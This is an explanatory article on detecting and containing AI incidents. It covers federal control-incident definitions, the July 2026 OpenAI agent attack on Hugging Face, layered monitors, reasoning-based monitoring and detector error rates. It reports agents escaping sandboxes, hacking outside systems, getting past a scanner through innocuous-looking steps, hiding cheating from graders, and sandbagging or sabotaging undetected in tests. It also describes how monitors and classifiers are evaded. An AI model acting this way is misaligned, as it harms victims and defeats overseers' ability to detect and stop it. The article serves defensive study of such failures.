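# Reliability of AI tools for investigating and containing AI incidents

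## AI incidents and the tools used to handle them

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or failure causes harm or breaks the limits its operator set. Many recent incidents involve agents, which are AI models that can use tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to take a series of actions towards a goal. An agent's trace is the recorded sequence of its messages, reasoning text, tool calls and results. A large group of agents produces far more traces than people can read in time to act, so the organisations responsible increasingly use other AI systems to detect a failure, work out what happened and stop it. Those systems also make mistakes, sometimes for the same reasons as the system that failed.

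### What counts as an incident

The US government's definitions come from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a voluntary guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published with two other federal bodies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). The guide uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence, not a machine cleverer than people, and "SI agent" to mean an AI agent. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, under the order, the new term covers the same technologies.

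In this guide, a control incident is an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit the task or maintain human oversight. These limits can be explicit or implicit, so an action can count even if the operator did not foresee and forbid it. The incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the organisation. A near-miss is an occurrence that does not become a control incident but carries a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A clear example would be an agent that probes its test environment for a way out but fails to escape.

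The key word in the definition is "uninstructed", which means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to act. This excludes two familiar kinds of attack, prompt injections and backdoors. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent obeys it as though the operator had written it. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has deliberately built into a model and that a chosen trigger sets off. In both cases the agent is following someone's instructions, so the agencies count the resulting actions as instructed. A legal commentary in the National Law Review frames the question as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. The distinction matters in practice because the operator has an attacker to shut out after an injection, whereas an uninstructed action comes from a fault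 in the model, the task or the limits around it.

A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, whereas a control incident originates with an AI system. The two overlap when an agent breaks into another company's servers. But an agent can also cause a control incident without hacking, by moving machinery, contacting a stranger or making a payment without authority. Older official language covered only cybersecurity incidents. For example, SecurityWeek reported on a CISA exercise about incidents that jeopardise the AI system itself or the systems and information attached to it. NIST is now considering a two-part revision of its general guidance, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

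In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga calls the agencies' exclusion of injected and backdoored agents a blind spot for the organisations that agents may attack. A security vendor has an interest in a wider remit, but the objection has force because a company under attack from an agent can rarely tell from its own logs whether anyone instructed the agent, and it has to stop the agent in either case. The broader term "AI incident" covers attacks by both instructed and uninstructed agents.

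### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was in that position in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked it. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a test that requires agents to exploit software flaws, and had switched off the safeguards used in its public products. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had missed warning signs since May.

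On 8 July, agents reached the public internet from an environment built to prevent it and set up an unsanctioned message board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents on the board by 13 July, over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut their access on 13 July. OpenAI reports that between those dates the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve datasets, obtained production credentials, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

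Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. On 19 July a security alert at OpenAI flagged other suspicious activity by its agents. Investigators connected the two on 20 July, and OpenAI announced the link the next day. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that all workloads using the research model's family were shut down, though it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the model responsible and halted its derivatives.

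The investigators disagree about why the agents attacked. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions and interpreted the whole intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's automated scorer worked. Their interpretation deserves more weight because they had the agents' reasoning text, while Hugging Face had to infer a motive from actions.

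Under the October definition, this was a control incident. It was also a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face, which could not have known before 20 July that it was a control incident. The word "uninstructed" in the definition is hard to apply here. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused over whether a step was authorised, after which another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. Considered alone, the first agent was instructed. But the definition covers "one or more" agents, which suggests judging the group as a whole, and nobody outside the group had given the order.

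### The stages of response and the tools in each

The agencies divide incident handling into five stages. Preparation means limiting what agents can reach, building ways to stop them, and rehearsing. Detection means watching for unexpected activity and checking that the monitoring works. Response means preserving and analysing evidence and shutting the activity down. Recovery means verifying containment, the measures that stop the incident from spreading or continuing, before agents resume work. Reporting means telling the affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public.

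A workshop programme from NIST (2026) lists the four phases of an older NIST life cycle: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. The newer scheme separates the analysis of evidence from detection and places it under response, alongside the shutdown. This separation suits AI tools because a language model that monitors an agent does quite different work from one that investigates an agent afterwards.

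| Tool | Stage | What it examines | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Prepare, detect | A single event, against a condition that a person wrote in advance | A block or an alarm |
| Defensive classifier | Detect | One input, output or action | A label: acceptable or suspect |
| Language-model monitor | Detect | Another system's activity while it runs | A score for how suspect the activity is |
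| Language-model analyst | Respond, recover, report | Logs and traces after an alarm | An account of what happened and why |
| Response agent | Respond | An alarm or an analyst's findings | A containment action, such as pausing an agent or revoking its credentials |

A fixed rule might block connections to any address not on an approved list, or raise an alarm when anything opens a decoy file. Rules are quick and anyone can inspect them, but they catch only what their author thought of. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop raised a similar concern about conventional monitoring of networks, machines and user identities, which they said may not capture prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorised agent actions.

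A defensive classifier is trained on examples, so it can recognise a suspect request even when no rule lists its wording. OpenAI's products use classifiers to stop models from pursuing high-risk hacking, and these were among the safeguards missing from the July evaluation. A classifier that sees one action at a time has trouble detecting harm that builds up over many innocent-looking steps. A language-model monitor can take in more context, including the agent's reasoning text if the operator records it. For example, a command to list a server's files may be routine in a maintenance job but suspicious after the agent has written that it is looking for passwords. Hugging Face used a language model in much this way to separate real signals from noise in its security data, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits that system with first revealing the July attack.

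The analyst starts work after an alarm. It depends heavily on the trace, because an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions and investigators cannot count on reproducing the incident. Two groups used language-model analysts on the July attack. Hugging Face ran them over more than 17,000 logged events and reports doing in hours what would usually take days. Wijk and colleagues also delegated much of their analysis of some 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents, and list this as a limitation because the agents were often unreliable. These reports don't conflict, since the first is about speed and the second is about accuracy. An analyst's account can also help at later stages, when its timeline goes into the report and operators replay the incident's trace to check that their new controls would have caught it.

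Unlike the other tools, response agents make changes to systems. A mistaken shutdown interrupts real work, which is more serious than the few minutes someone spends checking a classifier's mistaken label. The argument for using response agents is speed. MeriTalk reports a warning from the NIST workshop that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, and the federal practices include automatic shutdown of affected runs. Containment also involves more than cutting off one machine, because an agent may hold credentials for several connected services and continue operating through them. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's incident responders disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

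### Measuring a detector's errors

Four numbers help describe how well a detector works. The true positive rate is the share of real incidents that it flags; the rest are its misses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags. The base rate is the share of all examined events that are real incidents. Precision is the share of the detector's alarms that are real, and it depends on the other three numbers.

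Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent tasks in a week and 10 of them are real incidents, a base rate of 0.1%. Its detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 9 of the 10 incidents. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless tasks, which makes about 100 false alarms. Of 109 alarms, then, 9 are real, and the precision is about 8%. With T for the true positive rate, F for the false positive rate and b for the base rate:

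precision = (T × b) / (T × b + F × (1 − b))

Eleven out of twelve of this detector's alarms are false, even though its detection rate and false positive rate sound excellent. When incidents are rare, precision depends mainly on how often the detector flags harmless events. Catching all 10 incidents would raise precision only to 9%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

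The base rate is also the number operators are least likely to know. The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and puts the likely total above 80. Calculating a base rate from either figure would require the number of harmless runs in the same period.

A second check can improve low precision. Suppose a language-model analyst examines the 109 alarms and has the same error rates as the first detector. It would confirm about 8 of the 9 real incidents and only 1 of the 100 false alarms, for a precision near 90%. It would not catch the incident that the first detector missed, because it examines only the alarms. The calculation also assumes that the two tools err independently. If the analyst errs for the same reasons as the detector, it confirms the same false alarms and precision stays low. Engineers call this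 a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail for one shared reason.

Such a failure may come from a model's lineage, meaning the base model, training data and teacher models (models whose outputs it learned to imitate) that its developer used to build it. Models can share lineage to different degrees. On 19 July, agents running a second unreleased OpenAI model regained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system, using material that the earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI says this model belongs to the same family as its forthcoming Astra model but had different post-training, the late phase of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. The federal practices recommend cross-checking an investigation's key facts with models from outside the family of the model that failed. Investigators can follow that advice only after learning which model failed, and Hugging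 Face did not know this during its first days of work.

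## How automated detectors raise an alarm

Because detectors vary so much in cost, it makes sense to arrange them in layers. The cheapest layer examines everything and passes a small share to the next, and people see only what the last layer passes on. Any layer can miss an incident. Even when every layer works, an incident can continue because nobody acts on the alarm, which happened at OpenAI more than once in 2026.

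### One action, four layers

Suppose a company asks an agent to remove duplicate entries from a customer database. Halfway through, the agent copies the whole customer table to an outside storage service.

A fixed rule first checks the destination of the network traffic against a list of approved addresses, which takes almost no computation. The company keeps its own backups with this storage service, so the address is on the list and the copy goes ahead. The rule logs the time, the destination and the amount of data.

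A small classifier then scores the command. Some classifiers read text, such as a prompt or a tool call. Others, called probes, read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word. A probe needs little extra computation because the model has already computed those numbers, but only someone with access to the model's internals can use one. Hugging Face could not have used a probe on OpenAI's agents in July, since it had only its own logs and traffic. In the database example, a bulk copy is mildly unusual, so the classifier gives it a middling score, too low to block the action but high enough to send the session to a language-model monitor.

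The monitor reads the company's instruction, the agent's reasoning text, its tool calls and their results. Nobody asked for a backup, and just before making the copy, the agent wrote that the data should be somewhere it could reach after the task ended. The monitor returns a high score with a short explanation, pauses the agent and alerts a person.

The human reviewer receives the score, the explanation and the trace. She can also get information that no automated layer has, for instance by asking the colleague who set the task whether he wanted a copy. The other layers exist because her time is the scarcest resource in the system.

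Language-model monitors also take a lot of compute. AI News describes one at OpenAI that uses GPT-5.4 Thinking, at maximum reasoning effort, to read the full record of each agent session. OpenAI has since begun monitoring all tool-using work by customers' copies of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "significant compute cost" for this but gives no figure.

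The amount of computation a monitor needs depends partly on how often it runs. If it rereads the whole trace after every action, then over a session of n actions it reads 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 actions' worth of text. For 1,000 actions of equal length, that is about 500 times the length of the trace. Checking every 50 actions reduces the total to 10.5 times the length of the trace, but a harmful action may then be 49 steps old before the monitor reads it. Engineers can reduce the work by reusing earlier computation, but they still have to choose between less computation and a shorter delay.

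Some monitors start only after the agent has finished. According to AI News, OpenAI's system assigns a severity level within 30 minutes of a session's completion. That is prompt for a short task but slow for an agent that works all day. A monitor meant to block an action must return a result while the agent waits.

Anthropic used a layered detector to search old records after finding four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. A misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet. The detector first scanned about 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that contained such signs. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. It would have missed any incident whose transcript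 contained none of the signs, because Claude never reviewed the other 98%.

### Monitoring whole sequences of actions

OpenAI gave staff limited access to a model built to work alone for very long periods, and found that judging the model's actions one at a time had shortcomings. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two sessions from before the company paused that access.

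In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. Entrants to the public benchmark it was working on are asked to submit results on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then submitted its work on GitHub. Coding agents submit work there every day, and doing so was wrong here only because of the earlier instruction, which a check on that single action might not take into account.

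In the other session, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions from a test's server. A scanner blocked the first attempt, but the model then got past it with steps that each looked acceptable on their own. The model stated its purpose in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, so a monitor that read the whole session would have had the evidence.

Weak signals can add up to strong evidence of an incident, but a detector that discards its result after each action cannot combine them. Suppose one session in 1,000 is a real incident, and an agent takes 20 steps that are each 1.5 times as likely in an incident as in harmless work. No single step would justify an alarm. If the steps are independent, however, together they are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, times as likely in an incident, and the probability that this session is an incident rises from 0.1% to about 77%. Real steps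 are not independent, so the true figure would be lower.

OpenAI's new monitor reviews the whole session as it develops. When it finds signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to stop, but it timed out first, so its low severity rating seems to depend partly on luck.

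OpenAI published no detection rate or false alarm rate for the monitor. It says that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has kept tuning the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions. OpenAI also says it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access, although any that the monitor missed might have gone unnoticed.

Pausing to ask the user works only when a user is present. An automated evaluation may not have one, so the alert has to go to on-call staff.

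Checks on single actions still catch a lot. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a mode where a second model reviews any tool call that needs elevated permissions. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July run it tested. Those actions were hostile enough to be recognised individually. Monitoring sequences of actions is more useful when each step is innocuous, but it can miss activity split between agents if it covers one agent at a time. In July, one agent would find a credential and post it to the message board, and another would use it. OpenAI plans to make unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs a trigger for escalation.

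### Written reasoning as a signal

A sequence monitor gets much of its advantage from reading the agent's written reasoning, or chain of thought. OpenAI found that in the July incident its models sometimes tried to tamper with their own outputs to hide cheating from the automated graders, and were highly explicit about this in their reasoning. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its monitors read.

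GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's safety overview, Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they don't show that Astra does this in ordinary use. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

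Some of the evidence for that improvement is hard to interpret. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have behaved better, or its misbehaviour may have been harder to detect. If the flags depended on reasoning text, the drop could reflect both.

It is also unclear which tasks are affected. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking reasoning, and infers that the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It reasons that a hard task forces a model to write out its working, where a monitor can read it. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting lower monitorability "across most output token lengths", which suggests that the decline extends beyond short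 answers.

Future models may do less of their reasoning in text, which would leave detectors less to read. Astra reportedly uses a looped Transformer, which runs its calculations through the same layers several times and can therefore do more of the work without producing text. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the technique until a model's reasoning is completely opaque.

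Reasoning text can mislead a monitor even when the model has no instruction to evade one. In the most serious of Anthropic's four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic later ran its three main incidents through several detectors:

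| Detector | Result on the three main incidents |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions live | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Hacking classifiers used with Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers for dangerous autonomous actions | Would have blocked two |
| New monitors that read the reasoning afterwards | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident and caught the others |

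The monitors in the last row missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's account of where it was. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake. In July they reported that the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation, but later said they should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had written.

An incriminating passage in an agent's reasoning is a good reason to raise an alarm. Because an innocent passage is a poor reason to clear the agent, a monitor also needs to compare the reasoning with the agent's tool calls and network traffic. Operators still have good reason to record the reasoning. ExecutiveGov reports that participants at NIST's May workshop made collecting data on AI systems' reasoning a technical priority.

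### The warnings before the July attack

Hugging Face's language-model triage flagged the intrusion early enough for the company to cut off the agents two days after they got in. OpenAI had much longer to act, and its technical report describes three warnings before the attack.

On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. This was around the time agents first managed to reach the internet through the software server that hosted the board.

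On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a scan that looks for open connections on a network's machines. Responders traced the sweep to a run of the ExploitGym hacking test. They recognised that agents were using a server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised against stopping the run, saying it was unnecessary.

Late on 4 July, heavy agent activity caused a server outage, and an alert followed the next day. This time the responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level control. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

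OpenAI stopped the evaluation only after another alert, on 19 July, about unusual requests involving user identities and permissions. It began containment on 20 July, 55 days after the first sighting.

All three automated alerts came from conventional security and reliability monitoring, which detected the agents' effects on the network and the server but could not show what the agents were doing. OpenAI had concentrated its reasoning monitors on internal coding work rather than on research runs like these. On 5 July, responders dealt with a compromised server. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' communication.

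OpenAI also says the monitors it runs now would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim rests on a test that OpenAI ran itself, after it knew what to look for. Even if the claim is right, detection was not the main obstacle, because responders had already linked the message board to the evaluation on 27 June, two weeks before the breach.

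The more important change may be in how staff respond to alerts. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and if the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Staff would therefore need a positive reason to let a run continue, whereas the 27 June run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to a page.

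### Why other incidents stayed hidden

In some cases no live detector covered the behaviour. On 18 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. Anthropic also found its first three incidents by reviewing old transcripts, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It began the review after OpenAI disclosed the July attack. Better classifiers would not help in cases like these unless someone ran them on the right workloads.

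In other cases a detector was running but raised no alarm. Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 transcripts and relied on a search by AI agents. It missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, including one from January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Staff came across the set in August while assembling records for an outside investigator.

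The Medicare portal may be another example, this time on the victim's side. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the agent was repeatedly blocked and got around the blocks. A run of blocked requests is a warning, but the government did not learn of the breach until OpenAI wrote to it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

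OpenAI's warnings in May and June belong to a separate group of cases, in which people received the alarm but did not stop the activity. More sensitive detectors would do little to fix this problem and could make it worse, because extra false alarms give staff more reason to assume the next alarm is harmless.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police while performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form on the department's site for unsolved murders, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. Its instructions ruled out logging in and making purchases but did not mention forms. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September. Either no monitor covered the test or one did but raised no alarm. The police department's system marked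 the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Officials did not explain why the system marked it as spam, so it is hard to know whether it would catch another false tip.

### Detection and notification delays

Time to detection is measured from the agent's action until the operator discovers it, and time to notification until the affected organisation hears about it. Detection time depends mostly on detectors and notification time mostly on people, so a single figure for the delay can hide whether the detectors or the people were slow.

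| Incident (2026) | Agent's action | Operator's discovery | Notice to affected party |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July (9 days) | 20 July (same day) |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August (at most 54 days) | 10 September (at least 29 days later) |
| Anthropic, Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September (72 days) | 7 October (9 days later) |

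An opinion piece in TechRadar by a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga gives delays of 72 days for Anthropic, 84 days for OpenAI and about four months for Google, but these figures do not all measure the same thing. Anthropic's 72 days are its time to detection, while its time to notification was 81 days. The 72 days match the dates that the company gave the police, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* also reports.

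OpenAI's 84 days in the Medicare case are its time to notification. The figure also mixes time zones, because it runs from the US date of the breach (18 June) to the Australian date of the email (10 September). Using Australian dates for both, the interval is 83 days. So the two companies took almost equally long to tell the people affected, although the TechRadar figures put them 12 days apart. OpenAI found its incident sooner but then waited longer to tell them. OpenAI says it discovered the activity in mid-August, wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, and should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

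Google's figure is the least certain. It measures the time until the company confirmed an incident, which none of the other figures measure, and its only source is the TechRadar piece.

A notice can also be delayed after it arrives. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, had set up for security tips from the public and checked once a day. Staff read it almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

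Public disclosure often takes longer still. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, compiled 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. The company found a median of 70 days between an agent's first action and disclosure. The median excludes incidents that companies have found but not disclosed, and those that nobody has found.

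## How defensive classifiers are evaluated

An operator can measure detection delays only for incidents that have come to light. To estimate in advance how many incidents a detector will catch, its developers run it on cases with known labels. They define the event they want to catch, build and label test cases, choose a threshold, and report the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate. They then estimate how many alarms would be real, given the event's base rate in the detector's actual workload. The procedure is the same for small classifiers and language-model monitors because both produce scores that someone has to turn into decisions.

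### Defining the event and labelling the cases

A usable definition leads two people who read the same trace to give it the same label. "The agent misbehaved" is too vague, but "the agent sent company data to an outside address without an instruction to do so" can be checked. The readers also need to know what the agent was allowed to do. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the federal agencies ask operators to define each agent's security boundaries and scope of action. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend setting criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near-misses as part of preparation.

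The definition must specify what counts as one event. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reviewed 122 runs of a hacking test and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. A detector that caught one action in each of those 10 runs would have a true positive rate of 100% if AISI counted runs, but 53% if it counted actions.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained classifiers to stop people from extracting weapons information from a model. Anthropic first wrote a constitution, a set of plain-language rules that define which content is permitted and which is forbidden. For chemical weapons, the constitution permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then generated training examples for every category. Without the permitted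 categories, the classifier refuses too many harmless requests.

Testers need harmful cases to measure the true positive rate and harmless ones to measure the false positive rate. The most useful harmless cases look suspicious, such as when an agent that maintains a customer database makes a bulk copy that someone asked for.

Real incidents are rare, so most harmful test cases are staged. Harmless cases usually come from ordinary traffic, which nobody has read in full. Suppose 100,000 sessions presumed harmless contain 10 unnoticed incidents. A perfect detector would flag those 10, and a tester who assumed they were harmless would record a false positive rate of 0.01%. To avoid this, testers have to read the flagged sessions before counting them as errors.

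### Choosing a threshold

A detector raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more incidents but also flags more harmless events. A true positive rate means little by itself, since a detector that flags everything has a true positive rate of 100%. To compare detectors fairly, testers set each one to the same false positive rate. For a rate of 0.1%, they run the detector on a large set of harmless cases and choose the threshold that only one case in 1,000 exceeds. Then they run it on the harmful cases and count how many score above that threshold.

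*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the successor to the 2025 work, used this method, setting most of its classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One detector, a probe of the model's internal activations, still flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. An average over general conversation can hide that most false alarms fall on one group of users, here probably chemists and biologists. An operator whose agents do laboratory work would need to measure the false-alarm rate again on its own traffic.

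### Precision at the real base rate

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day and 10 of them are harmful. The detector catches 95% of harmful actions, or 9.5 a day on average. The number of false alarms depends almost entirely on the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 10,000 | 9.5 | About 0.1% |
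| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 9.5 | About 0.9% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 9.5 | About 9% |
| 0.001% | About 10 | 9.5 | About 49% |

If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alarm, reviewing the alarms in the first row takes about 834 hours a day, which would occupy more than 100 people on eight-hour shifts. The third row takes about nine hours a day. Half the alarms are real when the false positive rate roughly equals the true positive rate multiplied by the base rate. That product is 9.5 in a million here.

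The company in the earlier example had a precision of 8% with a false positive rate of 1%, because it judged whole tasks and one task in 1,000 was an incident. Here, one action in 100,000 is harmful. A false positive rate means little unless we know whether it is per action, per session or per day.

The argument comes from Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which dealt with software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small site that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about 10 records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, two of them intrusions. If the detector catches every intrusion and raises one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, about 58% of its alarms are still real.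 But with one false alarm per 1,000 harmless events, only about 2% of alarms are real, even if the detector catches every intrusion.

At that last setting, the site has about 100 false alarms a day, which one security officer might be able to check, but Axelsson doubted that anyone would. He found no computer security experiments on this, so he drew on studies of power stations, paper mills and large ships. Those studies suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. The share of alarms that are real therefore matters more than the number of alarms.

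Real base rates differ widely between workloads. Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). That is about two in 100,000, which matches Axelsson's assumption. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of its 122 runs. If a detector had a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% on both sets of runs, its precision would be about 89% on AISI's and 0.2% on Anthropic's. AISI counted a wider range of actions than Anthropic, which counted break-ins at real organisations, but the comparison still shows why a vendor's precision figure from one customer is a poor guide to the precision another customer will get.

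### Confidence limits on the miss rate

A detector that catches all 100 harmful test cases may still miss some real incidents. If its true miss rate is m, the probability that it catches all 100 independent cases is (1 − m)¹⁰⁰. At a miss rate of 3%, that probability is about 5%. So a test with no misses in 100 cases rules out miss rates above about 3% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

For larger tests, the upper limit on the miss rate after n cases without a miss is about 3/n. Showing that a detector misses fewer than one incident in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 harmful cases without a miss. One miss in 100 cases raises the upper limit to about 4.7%. A detector that catches 95 of 100 cases, like the one in the worked example, has a true positive rate between about 89% and 98%.

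The same limits apply to false alarms. If a classifier raises no false alarms in 10,000 harmless cases, its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 300 false alarms a day at 1,000,000 actions a day. To show that the rate is below 0.001%, a tester needs about 300,000 harmless cases without a false alarm. This is feasible because ordinary traffic is plentiful, but even thousands of realistic harmful cases are much harder to obtain.

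These calculations assume that the cases are independent. A hundred rewordings of one scenario provide much less evidence than a hundred different scenarios, since a detector that catches one version will probably catch most of the others. The calculations also assume that future incidents will resemble the test cases, which is unlikely when somebody is trying to get past the detector.

### Testing against attackers who adapt

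A static test uses a fixed list of known attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows something about the defence, tries an attack, looks at the result and revises the attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences adaptively. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its own safety rules, and others to stop prompt injections. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

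One of the defences had a reported attack success rate of 2%, which the adaptive attack raised to 96%. Four of the 12 defences were defensive classifiers. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of these and 71% against the fourth. The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 human participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively beat every defence, while an automated attack succeeded in 69% of cases. An operator that tests only with automated attacks may therefore overestimate its defences.

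Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a great deal of computing power to test whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it took. An operator cares about both. A detector that stops casual attackers and takes skilled ones a week to break is still useful, and the researchers agree that detectors can block unsophisticated attacks. They also warn against ranking the 12 defences by these results, because each faced a different test. The results still show that a low success rate on a fixed list of attacks is almost no guide to how a defence will perform against a determined attacker.

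In a control incident, the agent itself may act as the attacker, with no outsider involved. For example, a scanner blocked OpenAI's long-running model, which then found another way to its goal. NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. Still, an agent that is only pursuing its task is probably a weaker opponent than a research team that spends weeks on one detector. Miss rates from adaptive tests are therefore closer to a worst case than to the expected rate.

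### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

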